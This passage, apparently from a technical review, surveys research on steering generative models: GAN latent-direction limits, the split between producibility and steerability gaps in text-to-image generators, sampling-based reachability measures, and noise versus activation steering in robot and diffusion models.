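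The theorem also covers only the denoising network. Stable Diffusion's denoising produces 16,384 numbers, which a decoder turns into 786,432 pixel values, so no choice of noise can produce most arrays of pixels. A GAN with few latent numbers has a much narrower range of outputs still.

How far to search from the prior is therefore a practical choice. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) treats this distance as an adjustable setting when steering a flow model towards designs better than those in its training data. Searching farther from the prior reaches more of the best designs the model can produce, but the networks that score the designs make larger errors at greater distances. Which effect is stronger depends on the task.

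### How far one direction can move an image

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, measured how far latent moves could shift, zoom or recolour the images of BigGAN, a frozen GAN trained on 1,000 classes of photographs. To find a latent direction w for each edit, they made the edit directly on a generated image G(z), for instance by cropping and enlarging it, and adjusted w so that G(z + αw) came as close as possible to the edited image. Here α sets the strength of the edit, and all classes shared the same w.

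The moves worked only within limits. According to an object detector, shifting could move the most common position of an object's centre from the middle of the image to anywhere between 30% and 70% of its width or height. Beyond a vertical shift of about 150 pixels, or an eightfold zoom, the images became less realistic and FID rose. Sometimes the image stopped changing, as when a Persian cat reached a certain size, and no setting rotated a pizza.

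The limits differed between classes. The same direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, presumably because nearly all fire engines in the training photographs were red. To test this, Jahanian and colleagues took 100 classes and compared how much each property varied in the training photographs with how far they could shift its average in the generated images. They kept the edits small enough for the images to stay fairly realistic. The table gives the correlations for straight paths and for curved paths, where a small network chooses each step.

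| Property | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Vertical position | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Zoom | 0.37 | 0.60 |

A simple statistical argument gives reason to expect such a link. Suppose a property of the generator's ordinary outputs follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Keeping only the top 1% of outputs raises the property's average by 2.7σ, and keeping the top 0.01% raises it by 4.0σ. For a given fraction kept, the gain is proportional to σ, and making the selection a hundred times stricter adds only 1.3σ.

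However, squaring the correlations shows that the training spread accounts for only 8% to 36% of the variation between classes. Some of the rest may come from the search, since a class that responds poorly to the shared direction might respond well to one found for that class alone. The spread also doesn't strictly limit what a generator can produce, since StyleGAN could produce green faces although its training photographs contained none.

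A small experiment with handwritten digits gives better evidence that the training data matter. Jahanian and colleagues added edited digits to the training set of another GAN, and moving through its latent space then reproduced the edits more accurately. Training the generator and the latent direction together helped further. On CIFAR-10, none of these methods produced realistic edits.

In *The Steering Budget*, Rajendran (2026) tries to predict the limits of steering from the training data alone. The method sorts items into groups, such as crystals made of the same elements, and splits a property's variance into a part within groups and a part between them. A control that leaves the group fixed can use only the variance within it. For the band gap, which determines whether a crystal is a useful semiconductor, 98% of the variance lay between groups. By the same reasoning, choosing the noise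 for a fixed text prompt can't exploit differences between prompts. Rajendran acknowledges that the prediction fails for properties the generator reproduces badly.

### Asking people to reproduce the generator's own images

When someone fails to get the image they want, the generator may be unable to make it, or the person may be unable to steer there. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. Let r(x) be the value of output x to the user, and h the output the user ends up with. The shortfall from the best conceivable output then splits into two gaps:

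best conceivable r − r(h) = (best conceivable r − best producible r) + (best producible r − r(h)).

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Restricting a generator to a single output would close the steerability gap completely but greatly reduce producibility. Vafa and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off when they limited one image generator to fewer random seeds. People could steer it more accurately, but it could produce fewer of the images they might want.

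One study measured steerability alone by generating an image and asking people to reproduce it by prompting the same generator. The generator can certainly produce the target, so any remaining difference is a failure of steering. A rising reward can't show how much steering still falls short, because nobody knows the highest reward the generator's images could get.

The study covered ten text-to-image generators and 554 target images, with five prompts per attempt. Separate raters found 60% of the results unsatisfactory. The fifth image was closer to the target than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the improvement seems to have come from having several tries. A language model given only the participant's first prompt, without either image, wrote the same number of variations, and the best of these achieved 52% of the participants' improvement. The best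 of 20 variations achieved 87%.

Vafa and colleagues then let people steer by choosing images. In each round, the software made two random changes to the current image's noise and prompt encoding, and the user picked one of the results or kept the current image. In one version, a policy trained by reinforcement learning set the size of the changes based on the round and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. The table shows the average gain in similarity from first to last image for 500 participants using Stable Diffusion.

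| Steering method | Varied images | Tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing between random changes | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing, with trained size of change | 0.053 | 0.072 |

The full method more than doubled the gain from prompting, but slightly over half of that advantage came from letting users choose pictures, not from the policy. The standard errors are around 0.01, so the policy's contribution is uncertain, especially on the varied images. The comparison also favours choosing, because users who chose could keep a good image, while users who prompted could replace theirs with a worse one on the fifth prompt. Comparing each user's best image would have been fairer. DreamSim, the similarity network that scored the results, had also supplied the policy's training reward.

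A trained agent might reach an image that a person failed to reach. The participants had five attempts and had to describe what they wanted in words, whereas the digit agent had 500,000 trials, each with a numerical score. Direct access to the latent vector can also make an image much easier to reach. *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) used gradient descent to search for the vector behind an image the GAN had generated, resetting any entry that left the permitted range to a random value. According to *Generalized Latent Variable Recovery for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), this recovered the vectors almost perfectly when the prior was uniform. However, that search had the target image to compare against, which gives far more guidance than a classifier's score.

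Researchers could give a reward-trained agent the same task by sampling a latent vector, generating its image, showing the agent that image, and rewarding it for producing a similar one. The sampled vector reproduces the image exactly, so any remaining distance between the target and the agent's image would measure the agent's failure to find a perfect match.

### Formal measures of controllability

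*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from control theory. The reachable set contains every value of a property that some permitted input can produce from a given starting point. A system is controllable over a range of values if every value in that range is reachable from every starting point.

Nobody can test every input, so the method samples them. It divides the property into N bins and ignores any bin with a probability below p. To find all the other bins with a confidence of 1 − δ, it needs at least

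m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, and never fewer than N. For the ten digits, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, m is 528. If 528 random draws contain no 4, we can be 95% confident that 4s make up less than 1% of the generator's output. Lowering p to 0.0001 takes about 53,000 draws. No number of draws can prove that a 4 is impossible.

The guarantee holds only for the input distribution the samples came from. Sampling from the prior therefore doesn't show what an agent could reach by concentrating on unusual latent vectors. The method also can't detect how difficult scattered regions are, because random sampling finds them easily.

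Cheng and colleagues applied the method to prompts instead of latent vectors. Two of three small language models could reach every level of formality within five turns of dialogue if the first prompt included examples. The best image generator was typically off by about 3.5 objects when asked for between 0 and 20. A model that can reach every value may still miss the requested one. A larger language model covered more of the formality scale than smaller ones, but missed the requested level by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

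### Steering the internal activations instead

The agent chooses the starting noise once and can't correct the output while the generator is running. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) argues that reliable control requires such correction. Activation steering makes it possible by changing the values the network computes as it runs, without changing its weights.

Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, compare changing the noise with changing the activations in robot models. Their method learns a set of directions in the network's internal representation of a movement, measures how each one moves the gripper, and adds a suitable mixture of them at every denoising step. They argue that both approaches can reach the same movements, but that activations need a much smaller change. In the robot model π0.5, changing the noise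 by one unit altered the movement by only about 0.001 per entry on average, because most noise led to nearly the same movement. A change made near the end of denoising passes almost directly into the result.

On a set of difficult simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 5.3% of the time. Two methods that adjust the noise raised this to 7.2% and 7.3%, and activation steering raised it to 20.6%. All three methods received the position of the target object, and neither noise method trained an agent on rewards. This shows that activation steering finds good movements more easily than those two methods, but an agent trained on each task might reduce the difference.

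*Beyond Noise Steering* (Zhang, Sun and Xiu, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses both the starting noise and an adjustment to the generator's internal activations. On six simulated tasks, its episodes were 15% to 25% shorter than those of DSRL, which chooses only the noise. Shorter episodes show more efficient movements, but not necessarily a wider range of achievable tasks. The training objective has no term that keeps the adjusted activations close to those the generator produces by itself.

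Results also depend on which noise input the agent steers. Some robot models generate a predicted video along with the movement, each from its own noise. In *LoRN*, the 2026 paper on noise steering for robots, steering the video noise gave the highest average success in nine of ten combinations of model and task. An agent that fails when steering the movement noise may therefore succeed with the same frozen generator by steering another input.

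Getting a result by steering activations doesn't guarantee that some input would produce the same result. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that activation steering almost always puts a language model into internal states that no prompt can produce. The proof concerns text prompts, which form a countable set, so it doesn't carry over directly to continuous noise. Different internal states can also lead to the same output, so a prompt might still produce the steered output.

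*SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) steers the activations of a frozen Stable Diffusion model towards an artistic style, with a single setting that controls the strength. Across four styles, raising the setting always strengthened the style and gradually reduced the similarity to the original image, without the sudden failures that appeared when Wu and Summa trained small additions to the weights. They didn't compare this with steering the noise or ask people to judge the images. The steering module learned from about 250 pictures of each style, so some of what it adds may come from those pictures and not from the frozen generator.
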